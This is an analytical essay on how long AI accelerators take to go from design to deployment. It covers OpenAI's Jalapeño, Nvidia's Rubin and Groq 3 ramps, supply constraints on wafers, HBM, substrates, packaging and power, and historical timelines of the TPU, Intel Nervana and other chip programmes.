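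On December 1, Nvidia's Ian Buck said that shipments had passed 1,000 racks a month. That is at least 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month, according to a Korean news article, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). OpenAI needs almost the same number of Jalapeño chips, slightly more, for its 100-megawatt goal, and each Rubin GPU has two compute dies. Buck also said that only one month had passed between the first production rack and delivery to customers.

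Nvidia had big advantages in this phase. It had already built two generations of 72-GPU racks and had buyers and suppliers lined up. OpenAI had to develop its first rack along with its first chip. A forecast based only on the two tape-out dates would have had the chips arriving in volume at about the same time, an error of roughly a year.

Companies' descriptions of their progress are an unreliable guide to these stages, and a dated shipment is much better evidence. NVIDIA announced at its GTC Taipei event that Vera Rubin was ramping into full production, but said in the same announcement that the first production shipments would come in the autumn. In its August results, NVIDIA (2026) described the system as "now in full production" just as shipments were starting.

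### How far AI shortens design

OpenAI gives AI part of the credit for Jalapeño's speed. The most concrete figures concern area. Shan and colleagues report that AI made the vector units 8% smaller and the matrix engines 10% smaller. OpenAI hasn't published how much of the die these units take up. If the matrix engines take up 30% and the vector units 10%, the saving is

$$0.30 \times 0.10 + 0.10 \times 0.08 = 3.8\% \text{ of the die}$$

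The saved space is useful because OpenAI could fill it with more circuits, but a smaller circuit doesn't necessarily shorten the schedule. *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that human designers could have found all the improvements. He said the experts already had some of them on their lists but would have needed another month to get to them. He put the total time saved at only weeks.

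Futurum Group quotes Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, describing a broader use of AI. His engineers start hundreds of agents that run verification, timing closure and area optimisation overnight. The agents read the logs, look for the cause of a failure and adjust the settings for the next run. This could save more time than Brockman's optimisations did, because verification takes up so much of the schedule. If verification takes 9 months of an 18-month design and agents make it a third faster, the design takes 15.75 months at best. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown that would show the actual saving.

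Evidence from other companies mostly concerns single tasks. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* collects several examples:

- Samsung used Synopsys's AI tool on a 2-nanometre design and gained 12% in performance, with 25% less power and 5% less area.
- At the chipmaker Renesas, one engineer finished in 10 days a job that had previously taken several engineers months. On verification, another AI tool raised the company's productivity by 30%.
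- Engineers had used Cadence's tool, Cerebrus, in 180 tape-outs. Two years later the number was over 1,000.

These are real customers, but toolmakers choose which results to advertise. The Renesas engineer's months also can't simply be subtracted from the schedule, because other people were working on other parts of the chip at the same time.

Google has used AlphaChip, which uses reinforcement learning to place large blocks on a chip, for several generations of TPU. This shows that AI can do the job, but Google might have saved just as much time without it. In 2025, a team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California San Diego trained the public version of AlphaChip further and compared it with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. Simulated annealing was faster and did as well or better on public tests.

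In 2025, AI models' weakest area in chip design was writing the logic. They passed between 10% and 40% of the problems on CVDP, a test meant to resemble production work, according to figures from an Nvidia researcher that the essay cites. Coding models have improved enormously since, so today's models would probably score far higher. The 2025 scores still help explain Jalapeño, whose design was finished in November of that year.

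### Broadcom's blocks and an experienced team

Besides AI, Broadcom's involvement made the project unusual. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom reuses a lot of its logic from one custom chip to the next. A block that already works in another chip needs much less design and verification. Broadcom also handled the physical implementation and already knew how to get a large AI chip through TSMC's factories.

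Futurum Group also cites Broadcom's new method of stacking processor dies face to face as a factor, but it probably mattered little because Jalapeño has only one compute die. Broadcom's longer experience with placing a die beside HBM is more relevant.

OpenAI's team was new, but its leader, Richard Ho, had helped build several generations of Google's TPU and had earlier co-founded a company that made verification tools (Optica, *Richard Ho*).

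Broadcom can't be the whole explanation, because Google also works with Broadcom and still gives two to three years as the normal time. But Google's figure includes the time to deployment. Jalapeño's first deployment is planned for 22 months after initial design, which is slightly faster than Google's range, or 29 months after the first hiring, which is in the middle of it.

The comparison with the usual 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out also depends on the starting point. OpenAI was 9 to 15 months faster if the count starts at the initial design, but only 2 to 8 months faster if it starts at the first hiring. The longer count includes time spent hiring a team, which an established chip company wouldn't have needed. AI accounts for only part of any saving, because Broadcom's blocks and experienced engineers also contributed. It seems plausible that AI saved a few months, and nothing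 OpenAI has published supports a much larger figure.

### The factory time that remains

Even a large speed-up in design has a limited effect on the total. If design normally takes $D$ months, AI makes it $a$ times as fast and the later stages take $R$ months, the total is

$$T = \frac{D}{a} + R$$

Take 18 months for a normal design and Jalapeño's planned schedule for everything after tape-out, which is 13 months to the first deployment and 25 to most of the output:

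| Speed-up in design | Months to tape-out | Months to first deployment | Months to most of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 31 | 43 |
| 2 times | 9 | 22 | 34 |
| 4 times | 4.5 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| Instant design | 0 | 13 | 25 |

Doubling the speed of design shortens the time to large-volume production by only 21%. Even if AI could design a chip instantly, most of the output would still be two years away on this schedule. If production ramped up after tape-out as quickly as Nvidia's, the wait would be a little over one year.

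AI can also save time after tape-out. Codex has already shortened the software part of Jalapeño's bring-up. Better verification could make a revised stepping unnecessary, which would save at least the three months that Blackwell lost. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* reports that computing a mask now takes one night instead of two weeks, although this comes mainly from moving the calculation from CPUs to GPUs. Wafers still spend months in the factory, and AI does not shorten tests that run for a fixed time, such as 1,000 hours.

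OpenAI's second chip was already deep in development in August. Futurum Group suggests watching whether it reaches tape-out faster than the first, as a test of whether AI has permanently shortened design. The second chip also benefits from a complete team and the blocks that OpenAI and Broadcom designed for Jalapeño, so a faster tape-out wouldn't prove that AI was the cause. A slower one would be more informative, since it would suggest that the first chip's nine months depended on circumstances OpenAI couldn't repeat.

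## From working chip to running data centre

Jalapeño's new stepping explains part of the wait for large volumes, but a chip can stay scarce for a year or more after its design is finished, even if the design has no faults. The chipmaker needs wafers, packaging, memory, substrates and testing before it can sell the chip. The buyer then needs servers, a building and power.

None of these inputs can replace another, so the scarcest one limits output. Each Rubin module contains two compute dies and eight stacks of HBM, and it sits on one substrate, the small board that connects it to the rest of the server. Suppose Nvidia can get 200,000 dies, 640,000 stacks and 90,000 substrates in a month:

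$$\min\left(\frac{200{,}000}{2},\ \frac{640{,}000}{8},\ 90{,}000\right)=80{,}000 \text{ modules}$$

HBM is the limit here, so more wafers or substrates wouldn't produce a single extra module.

### Waiting in a queue and building a factory

"Lead time" can mean two very different things. One is the wait for an order from a factory that already exists. If $B$ is the number of units that other customers have already ordered, $C$ is the factory's monthly output and $p$ is the time needed to make one unit, then

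$$\text{wait} = \frac{B}{C} + p$$

If a packaging line makes 10,000 modules a month and each module takes two months to complete, a backlog of 90,000 modules would delay a new order by nine months. The order would be delivered after about 11 months instead of two.

The other meaning is the time from the decision to invest until the new capacity starts production. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated this at about two years for a major upgrade of an existing chip factory and four to five years for a new one. The machines alone, many of them from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

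New capacity helps a waiting customer only if it arrives before the customer's turn. Doubling the packaging line's output after six months would cut the 11-month wait to nine and a half months, but doubling it after a year would not shorten it.

### Wafers

TSMC makes the processor dies for nearly every large AI chip. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large. Customers keep raising their orders while TSMC expands, and Wei could not tell whether the gap would grow or shrink, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, a Chinese report on TSMC's results (郑, 2026).

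Once TSMC starts a customer's wafers, it needs three to four months to finish them. New factories take far longer. *台积电法说会*, 张's account of the same results call, reports that TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way. One is an additional 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, where TSMC plans to start volume production in the first half of 2028. Another is its second Arizona factory, where the building is complete and TSMC is installing the machines. TSMC has brought the start of production there forward to the third quarter of 2027.

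The Tainan factory would therefore take 15 to 20 months from its announcement. The Arizona factory, which TSMC announced in December 2022, will have taken nearly five years. The Tainan factory has the advantage of being next to existing factories with experienced staff, but TSMC may also have started planning and preparing it long before October.

A chip designer can't easily avoid the queue by switching to a less crowded manufacturing process, because engineers would have to redo the chip's physical layout. TSMC expects to double its output of 2-nanometre chips in 2027, but that does little to shorten the wait for a chip designed for 3 nanometres.

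### Packaging

TSMC's packaging lines are also full, and Nvidia has reserved about 60% of their capacity. In a large module, the dies and HBM sit on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring, and TSMC makes these interposers on wafers too.

Modules are getting bigger, which uses up some of the new capacity. TSMC already produces packages with five times the largest area its machines can print at once, and is developing packages with 9 and 14 times that area. The printing limit is about 860 square millimetres and a wafer has about 70,700, so by area alone a wafer has room for at most 16 interposers of the current size, 9 of the next size and 5 of the largest. The real numbers are lower because rectangular interposers don't fill a round wafer. Going from 5 to 9 times the limit requires 80% more interposer wafers for the same number of modules, although each module can also hold more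 computing power.

Nvidia has been looking for packaging outside TSMC. In July it signed a multi-year, $1.5 billion agreement with Amkor, an American packaging company (Evertiq, *Nvidia, Amkor sign $1.5 billion chip packaging agreement*, 2026). The agreement includes a prepayment to help Amkor expand in the United States (Hsiao, *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands*, 2026). Amkor also plans to more than quadruple its interposer wafer capacity in South Korea by the end of 2028.

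### Memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. It was already in short supply in July 2026, when *Nvidia shrugs off HBM shortage, bets on AI infrastructure* (Liang, 2026) described Jensen Huang as unworried by the shortage.

A memory maker can convert some production lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM faster than it can build a new factory. But Micron has said that a gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of DDR5, the current standard memory. Each extra gigabyte of HBM made this way therefore displaces about three gigabytes of ordinary memory, which servers also need.

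A new memory plant takes about as long as a quick expansion at TSMC. SK Hynix announced its M15X plant in April 2024 and planned to complete the building 19 months later, in November 2025. It then had to install more machines and raise production gradually.

### Substrates

A substrate is far simpler than a processor, but a shortage of substrates can still delay one. High-end substrates have an insulating film called ABF between their layers. In August 2026, *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026) reported that Nvidia, AMD and the big cloud companies had reserved capacity through 2028 and were already pressing suppliers to plan expansions for 2029 and 2030. In October, *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026) reported that the 2026 shortage was likely to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

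Factories also open gradually. Ibiden, a Japanese supplier, planned to start its new Ono plant at 25% of capacity in late 2025 and reach 50% by March 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia supplier Ibiden considers faster expansion to meet AI demand*. Its customers were asking about the next expansion before the plant opened.

EconoTimes' *Ibiden Approves ¥171.5 Billion for GPU Packaging-Substrate Production at Ono* (2026) reported on November 30 that Ibiden had approved about $1.07 billion for another factory at Ono, with the first output in fiscal 2030. That fiscal year starts in April, so the wait from approval to first output is at least 41 months. Ibiden is also considering up to four factory buildings for as much as ¥2 trillion, but it has not funded the larger plan.

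### Testing and servers

Companies test dies before packaging, because one bad die would waste the good memory packaged with it, and they test the finished modules again. Nvidia expects its testing capacity to double between 2026 and 2027. Companies can expand testing capacity faster than any other part of the supply chain, because it needs machines and floor space but no new manufacturing process.

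The tested modules go to server makers. In May, more than 350 factories in 30 countries were helping to produce Vera Rubin systems (NVIDIA, 2026). Huang said in June that Nvidia had doubled its capacity for the second half of the year but that it was still "tight all over the supply chain" (Taipei Times, *Nvidia to expand capacity through next year*, 2026). With so many factories, assembly is probably less of a limit than the supply of parts, especially since Nvidia delivered its first Vera Rubin racks only a month after the first one came off the production line.

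The announced expansions differ greatly in speed. This table counts from each public announcement to the event in the third column, using the companies' own plans:

| Expansion | Announcement | Planned finish | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing in Singapore, for Nvidia | October 2026 | Volume production, February 2027 | 4 |
| Testing in the United States, for Nvidia | October 2026 | Volume production, April 2027 | 6 |
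| TSMC's extra 3-nanometre factory in Tainan | October 2026 | Volume production, first half of 2028 | 15–20 |
| SK Hynix's M15X memory plant | April 2024 | Completed building, November 2025 | 19 |
| Unimicron's substrate lines in Taiwan | October 2026 | Full production, mid-2028 | 20 |
| Amkor's interposer lines in South Korea | October 2026 | Full expansion, end of 2028 | 26 |
| Ibiden's new substrate factory | November 2026 | First output, fiscal 2030 | 41–52 |
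| TSMC's second Arizona factory | December 2022 | Volume production, third quarter of 2027 | 55–57 |

The shortest times probably understate how long new projects will take. No one builds and equips a test facility from nothing in four to six months, so the suppliers must have started before Nvidia announced the agreements.

### One supply for GPUs and dedicated accelerators

Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and OpenAI's Jalapeño all need HBM and TSMC's wafers. When the factories that make these are full, a successful new design mostly takes capacity from other chips.

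Suppose a new chip gets a share $q$ of the scarcest input and does $r$ times as much computing with each unit of it as the chips it displaces. The world's output of computing power then rises by

$$q(r-1)$$

If the new chip gets 10% of the input and is 30% better, total output rises by 3%. A forecaster who adds the new chip's production to the existing total would expect a rise of 13%.

The scarce input also determines which design is best. Google's TPU v6e nearly matched the H100's peak arithmetic with two stacks of HBM instead of five. A factory could use 1,000 stacks to make 200 H100s or 500 TPU v6es, so in an HBM shortage the TPUs would provide almost 2.5 times as much peak arithmetic. Decode would benefit much less, because it depends on HBM and each TPU has less of it.

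Chips that don't need the scarcest input can add to total supply. For example, Groq 3 and Cerebras's wafer-scale chips don't use HBM, though they still need leading-edge wafers.

### Nvidia's October agreements

New capacity takes so long to build that large buyers reserve it before it exists. On October 21, Nvidia announced agreements with six suppliers. Three of them make substrates: Ibiden, Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea and Unimicron of Taiwan. The others are Amkor for packaging, King Yuan Electronics for testing and Siliconware Precision for optical engines, which convert electrical signals into light for the links between servers. Huang said the reason was that demand is "extraordinary" and capacity is "the constraint."

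The usual tool is a prepayment, in which the buyer gives the supplier money to expand in return for a claim on the future output. *英伟达与供应链伙伴扩大产能，未来三年基板产能计划提升至2.5倍* (张) gives the fullest account of the terms. King Yuan receives $1.1 billion for a test facility in the United States, and Ibiden receives billions of dollars to triple the capacity of its Ono plant, with the extra output starting in the first quarter of 2028. Siliconware plans to make 15 times as many optical engines by mid-2027 and to double that by the end of 2028.

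Samsung Electro-Mechanics can supply substrates sooner because it has existing lines. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Targets 2.5 Times Current Substrate Capacity Over Three Years* (2026) reports that the company's deliveries to Nvidia begin in 2026, and that it expects to allocate a significant share of its annual substrate output to Nvidia by 2028. In November Nvidia added an agreement with Kinsus, another Taiwanese company, which plans to increase its substrate capacity for Nvidia by more than 3.5 times by the third quarter of 2028.

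Together, the three October substrate agreements are meant to raise capacity to 2.5 times its current level within three years, or about 36% a year. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If Nvidia's part of it kept tripling every year while its substrate supply grew by 36%, each unit of substrate capacity would have to support 2.2 times as much new computing power as the year before. That is faster than chips normally improve, so either growth in computing power will slow or Nvidia will need still more substrate suppliers.

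*Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes Nvidia as reserving capacity at nearly every stage. For a later entrant, the main problem is timing. A firm that starts designing a chip now would normally tape out in 18 to 24 months and need large numbers of substrates in 2029, and buyers are already negotiating for that year. The firm would therefore have to commit money to capacity before it has a design. If the chip arrives a year late, the firm may have nothing to put on the substrates. A delay is much less risky for Nvidia, because it can often use reserved capacity for another product.

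But the agreements also add supply, because some of the new factories would be smaller or later without Nvidia's money. If a supplier has 100 units of capacity and Nvidia pays for 50 more, other customers still have access to the original 100. They lose out only when Nvidia also reserves existing lines, as at Samsung Electro-Mechanics, or when the supplier runs out of engineers and machines for anyone else's expansion.

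Suppliers also have a reason to keep other customers. Wang explains in her October article that substrate makers fear their factories will sit idle if AI demand falls, so they accept orders from AMD, Intel and Broadcom, which are willing to share the risk. An entrant without its own reservations can share Broadcom's, as OpenAI does for Jalapeño.

The new capacity may not end the shortage. 张 expects the supply constraint to ease substantially in 2027 and 2028, but Wang expects the substrate gap to widen in those same years. Supply will grow a lot in both years. Whether it catches up depends on demand, and TSMC, which sees more of the orders than anyone else, declined to predict that.

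### Buildings and power

Finished racks need a building that can power and cool them. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a typical large data centre takes one to two years to build, one that needs more than a gigawatt takes one to three years, and a large power plant takes two to three years. The power plant estimate is deliberately optimistic, because American plants of 100 to 1,000 megawatts have historically taken two to six years.

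The best-known exception is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis in 2024. xAI had more than 100,000 H100s ready in 122 days, three to six times as fast as the typical range. Other companies' largest sites are much slower:

| Site | Power | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, xAI | about 300 megawatts after expansion | 122 days to complete the first phase |
| Abilene, built by Crusoe and used by OpenAI | 1.2 gigawatts | about 2 years from the start of construction to the planned finish in 2026 |
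| Hyperion, Meta | over 1.5 gigawatts | 4 to 5 years to the planned finish in late 2029 or 2030 |

xAI skipped the two slowest steps. It moved into a disused appliance factory instead of constructing a building, and it brought in portable gas turbines instead of waiting for a full connection to the grid. It was also buying a chip that Nvidia had been making for nearly two years. Colossus therefore shows how fast a determined company can install mature chips in an existing building, but it is a poor guide to the time from a new chip to a gigawatt site.

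A firm can start building a data centre before the chips are ready. If a chip takes 30 months and a building takes 24, the firm can finish both in 30 months by working on them in parallel. But it then has to choose the power supply and cooling before it knows exactly what the racks will need.

Nvidia currently produces 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, whose GPUs together draw 130 to 166 megawatts, depending on the configuration. To power these GPUs, Nvidia's customers need another site as powerful as Colossus about every two months. The rest of the rack and the cooling need additional power.

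Renting a data centre can be much faster than building one. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the original Colossus, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. Anthropic gained a very large data centre without waiting for construction, but the deal did not add to the world's supply of computing power.

### From sale to operation

Chip sales overstate the computing power available for use, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were operating if installation took one quarter, or about 12 million if it took two.

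Epoch AI obtained these estimates by looking up how many chips companies had sold one or two quarters earlier. The gap is large because sales were growing so quickly. If the total sold grows by a factor $g$ each year and installation takes $L$ years, the operating share is

$$g^{-L}$$

If the total triples every year and the lag is one quarter, the share operating is $3^{-0.25}$, or 76%, close to Epoch's 80%. If the total only doubled each year, the same lag would leave 84% operating. A slowdown in sales would therefore narrow the gap even if nobody installed chips any faster.

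The one-quarter lag is an assumption based mainly on CoreWeave, which said in May 2025 that it needed about three months from delivery to first revenue. By late 2025, it had cut this to "within weeks". But CoreWeave specialises in installing GPUs, so it is probably faster than the average cloud company. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that Microsoft had chips in storage because it lacked powered buildings for them. Nvidia may also record a sale when it ships chips to a server maker, before the cloud company receives them. One quarter seems a reasonable central estimate, but the true average could easily be longer.

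### From first delivery to flagship model

A new chip can be running in many data centres and still have little effect on the main models people use. Developers need enough hardware to serve a flagship model to all their users, so the hardware they own or rent in bulk matters more than the newest hardware they can get.

Memory explains much of this. A model with 2 trillion weights at one byte each takes up 2 terabytes. A standard server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes of memory, so the model would have to be split across at least four servers, with slow traffic between them. A GB200 rack has about 14 terabytes and could hold the whole model and the caches of many users. A developer that has mostly H100s will therefore prefer a smaller flagship model, even if it also has some GB200 racks.

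Judging by Nvidia's recent systems, cloud customers get general access roughly 6 to 9 months after the first deliveries, and developers need another 12 to 18 months to get enough systems to serve many users. The total is 18 to 27 months. Nvidia had planned to release GB200 in 2024, but it reached cloud customers in meaningful numbers around spring 2025, so it would mainly affect the flagship models of 2026.

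The second stage takes so long partly because many buyers share the output. Measured by peak 8-bit arithmetic, a Vera Rubin rack equals about 640 H100s. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the world's operating total. If Nvidia's output were 1,000 racks a month, a developer that received 15% of them would need about 18 months to get that much computing power in Rubin GPUs. Nvidia will probably raise its output and shorten that time, but the developer's needs will grow too.

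The histories of some well-known models fit the timetable loosely. Epoch AI's essays identify the training hardware for GPT-4 and Grok 3, and Meta and Google have described theirs:

| Model | Training chip | First shipment or announcement of the chip | Model's release | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | A100 | May 2020 | March 2023 | 34 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | H100 | October 2022 | February 2025 | 28 |
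| Llama 3 (Meta) | H100 | October 2022 | April 2024 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | TPU v5p | December 2023 | March 2025 | 15 |

This test is indirect because it uses the chips that trained each model, while the timetable concerns the chips that serve it. The result also depends on the choice of model. Grok 3 and Llama 3 were both trained on H100s but came out 10 months apart, and xAI, which made Grok 3, didn't exist when Nvidia shipped the first H100s. Google was the fastest of the four, perhaps because it designs its own chips and doesn't have to compete with other buyers for the first ones.

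GPT-4.5 is a better test of the serving side. OpenAI released this very large model in February 2025, when most of OpenAI's GPUs were still H100s or older, and charged 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o. It withdrew the model from its API that July. One would expect this if the model had arrived before the hardware that could serve it cheaply, but customers may also have decided it wasn't good enough to justify the price.

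The growth of OpenAI's fleet suggests that the timetable may be too slow. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell GPUs provided most of OpenAI's computing power by the end of 2025, about a year after the first deliveries. But that estimate counts each Blackwell GPU as several H100s and includes Blackwells in ordinary eight-GPU servers, which have much less memory than a full rack. OpenAI could therefore have had most of its computing power in Blackwell GPUs and still lacked enough large racks to serve a much bigger model to everyone.

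## How chip firms' changes of strategy became products

The delays described so far begin when a firm starts work on a particular chip. Forecasters often get an earlier signal, such as a firm buying a start-up or deciding to rely less on another company's GPUs. In nine cases with usable dates, the first product went into use 8 to 55 months after such a move, with a median of 39 months.

### Thirteen programmes on one timeline

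In this table, the decision is the earliest date at which the firm had clearly committed itself. This is when it started the project or made a purchase or, if neither is available, when it made a public statement. First use is when the chip was doing real work for its owner, was available for cloud customers to rent or was shipping in production.

| Programme | Decision | Announcement | Tape-out or first silicon | First use | Volume |
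|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v1 | About the end of 2013 | May 2016 | n/a | Early 2015 | 2015 |
| Google TPU v2 | 2014 | May 2017 | n/a | May 2017 | n/a |
| Nvidia V100, the first GPU with matrix units | About 2013 | May 2017 | By May 2017 | Third quarter of 2017 | Late 2017 |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX | By September 2025 | September 2025 | n/a | None | None (dropped by March 2026) |
| Nvidia Groq 3 | December 2025 | March 2026 | About December 2025 | August 2026 | August 2026 |
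| Intel Nervana | August 2016 | October 2017 | 2017 | November 2019 | None (cancelled January 2020) |
| Intel Gaudi | December 2019 | June 2019, by Habana | By June 2019 | October 2021 | Missed Intel's sales target |
| Intel Falcon Shores | By February 2022 | February 2022 | n/a | None | None (cancelled January 2025) |
| Amazon Inferentia, later Trainium | n/a | November 2018 | n/a | December 2019 | October 2025 |
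| Microsoft Maia | 2019 | November 2023 | By November 2023 | Early 2024 | Not with the first chip |
| Meta MTIA | 2020 | May 2023 | n/a | By April 2024 | By March 2026 |
| Tesla Dojo | By April 2019 | August 2021 | By August 2021 | July 2023 | None (closed August 2025) |
| Tesla AI5 | By June 2024 | June 2024 | By April 2026 | Planned for 2027 | Planned for mid-2027 |

Where only the year of a decision is known, the intervals below start in the middle of that year, so they may be off by up to six months. Nvidia's 2013 date is the least precise because it marks a change of priorities rather than the start of work on a chip.

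| Interval | Cases | Median (months) | Range (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to first use | 9 | 39 | 8 to 55 |
| Announcement to first use | 10 | 8 | −15 to 28 |
| Tape-out to first shipment (Groq 3 and Rubin) | 2 | 9 | 8 to 10 |
| First use to more than 100,000 chips (Rubin, Meta, Amazon) | 3 | 23 | 3 to 70 |

The median of 39 months is longer than the two to three years that Jouppi and colleagues give as normal, partly because it includes the time firms spent hiring, changing plans and building first attempts they never used widely.

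Announcements are a much worse starting point than decisions for measuring how long a chip takes to arrive. Google revealed TPU v1 about 15 months after deploying it, while Intel promised its first Nervana chip for the end of 2017 and shipped a production version two years later. The median of 8 months from announcement mostly reflects when firms choose to announce their chips.

### Google's fifteen months

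Google first discussed a chip for neural networks in 2006 but decided that the spare capacity in its data centres was enough, according to The Chip Letter's *Google's First Tensor Processing Unit*. In 2013 its engineers calculated that if people spoke to their phones for three minutes a day, recognising the speech on CPUs would take two to three times as many servers as Google had.

Google then designed, verified, built and deployed a chip in 15 months, according to *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017). Sources differ slightly on when the project started. The Chip Letter dates the first TPUs in data centres to early 2015, which implies a start in late 2013, while Google's slides for *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* give 2014. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on May 18, 2016 that TPUs had been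 running for more than a year, so a 15-month project must have started by mid-February 2014.

The team wasn't even complete when the work began. Sato and Young quote Jouppi as saying that Google was still hiring circuit designers and verification engineers while it built the chip. But Google made the job easier in several ways:

- It used a 28-nanometre process that was already old and well understood, and a low clock rate, which made timing closure easy.
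- It based the design on systolic arrays, which researchers had described in 1978.
- It put the chip on a card that fitted into a server's disk slot, so it didn't need new servers.
- It installed FPGAs in its data centres six months before the TPU arrived, to find problems with deploying a new kind of accelerator.

Google's 15-month schedule also took luck or great care. Jouppi says the company shipped the first silicon without bug fixes or mask changes. Revising the silicon usually takes three to nine months, so one serious bug could have extended the schedule to 18 to 24 months.

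Later TPUs have taken longer. Google started TPU v2 in 2014, before v1 had shipped, and deployed it in May 2017, 29 to 40 months later. The chip needed a new memory system, links between chips and arithmetic precise enough for training. During development, Google also had to enlarge its vector unit to support batch normalisation, a technique published in early 2015 that made training up to 14 times faster.

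TPU v3 came only a year after v2. The Next Platform's *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google's TPU Design Team* quotes the designers as calling it a "mid-life kicker". They kept the 16-nanometre process, doubled the number of matrix units and raised the clock from 700 to 940 megahertz. Those two changes explain the entire increase in peak arithmetic:

$$46 \times 2 \times \frac{940}{700} \approx 123 \text{ trillion operations per second}$$

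TPU v4, the next chip made on a newer manufacturing process, took Google another three years. A forecaster going only by v2 and v3 would have expected it in 2019.

Competitors learned about Google's TPU work late. Intel bought Nervana, a start-up designing a neural-network chip, in August 2016, less than three months after Google revealed the TPU. By then, Google had been running TPU v1 for over a year and was nine months from deploying v2.

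### Nvidia's turn to deep learning

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 but was slow to see that neural networks would become the main use of its GPUs. In 2009 it turned down a request for a free GPU from Geoffrey Hinton, a leading neural-network researcher. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has since admitted to missing the early signs. Nvidia made deep learning a priority around 2013, after neural networks trained on its GPUs had started winning image-recognition contests.

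A large order from Google soon confirmed Nvidia's change of strategy. The Chip Letter reports that Google bought 40,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2014 for about $130 million, or $3,250 each, to train its models while it designed its own chip for inference.

Nvidia responded first with software, releasing cuDNN, a library of fast kernels for neural networks, in September 2014. Anyone who already owned a suitable GPU could use it immediately. In 2016 the P100 GPU ran 16-bit arithmetic at twice the rate of 32-bit, and in 2017 the V100 added matrix units. So customers waited about a year for the first results of Nvidia's new strategy and about four years for circuits designed specifically for it. A start-up that began in 2013 with no installed chips would have had nothing to offer for its first few years.

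In 2023 Nvidia told investors that it would release new data-centre GPUs every year instead of every two years. It has kept to that schedule by alternating new designs with improved versions of existing ones, such as GB300 in mid-2025. The gap between completely new designs has narrowed much less, from about 26 months between the first shipments of the H100 and GB200 to about 20 months between those of GB200 and Rubin.

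### Buying Groq's next chip

Nvidia's fastest change of strategy began on Christmas Eve 2025, when it agreed to license Groq's technology and hire most of Groq's leaders. It announced Groq 3 less than three months later, on March 16, 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts the Groq 3 language processing unit* (2026) reported. On August 24, eight months after the deal, NVIDIA (2026) said that Groq 3 racks were in full production.

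Nvidia could do this because Groq had nearly finished the design. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* says Groq was already taping out its next chip when it signed the deal, after missing deadlines its chief executive had set. Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) also assumes that most of the development came before the deal.

The earlier history gives a more realistic figure. In August 2023 Groq (2023) announced that it had chosen Samsung to manufacture its next chip. Samsung makes Groq 3 on a 4-nanometre process, according to SamMobile (2026). If this is the same project, it took exactly three years from the manufacturing contract to full production, and Nvidia owned the rights for only the last 22% of that time. (Groq may have discarded one design and started another in between, in which case the final chip took less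 time but the strategy took just as long.)

Nvidia avoided the design work but still had to wait for the chip to be manufactured. Groq 3 took eight months to go from tape-out to production, close to the ten that Rubin needed. It probably helped that Nvidia used Samsung, since TSMC's lines were full, and that Groq 3 needs no HBM.

The deal cost about $20 billion, 40 times the $500 million that industry sources say it costs to design an advanced AI chip. Nvidia also got an experienced team, and a possible competitor lost most of its leadership. If a new design would have taken 30 months, the purchase brought the product forward by nearly two years, which may have been worth several billion dollars to a company with Nvidia's sales.

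A chip in full production is also not necessarily in use. In its August announcement, Nvidia said only that Nebius, the first cloud company to adopt Groq 3, "plans to" offer it. Nvidia had already described all seven chips in the Vera Rubin family, including Groq 3, as "in full production" in March (NVIDIA, 2026), and it announced this again in August.

In September 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a GPU with cheaper memory for prefill. By March 2026 Groq 3 had displaced it from Nvidia's roadmap, according to 3DTested (2026), even though Groq 3 handles decode instead of prefill. Nvidia presumably didn't know when it announced CPX that it would buy Groq's technology three months later, and outside forecasters had even less chance of predicting it.

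### Intel's purchases and cancellations

Intel also entered the dedicated accelerator market through an acquisition, with much worse results. Nervana had an architecture but no finished chip when Intel bought it in August 2016. In October 2017 Intel said it would ship a Nervana processor by the end of that year, but it used this version mainly as a prototype for software developers. A commercial version for training, NNP-T, reached production in November 2019, 39 months after the purchase.

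One month later, Intel bought Habana, an Israeli start-up with a competing training chip called Gaudi, for about $2 billion. In January 2020 Intel stopped developing NNP-T, Nervana's chip, which had been in production for less than three months. Anyone who had written software for it had to start again.

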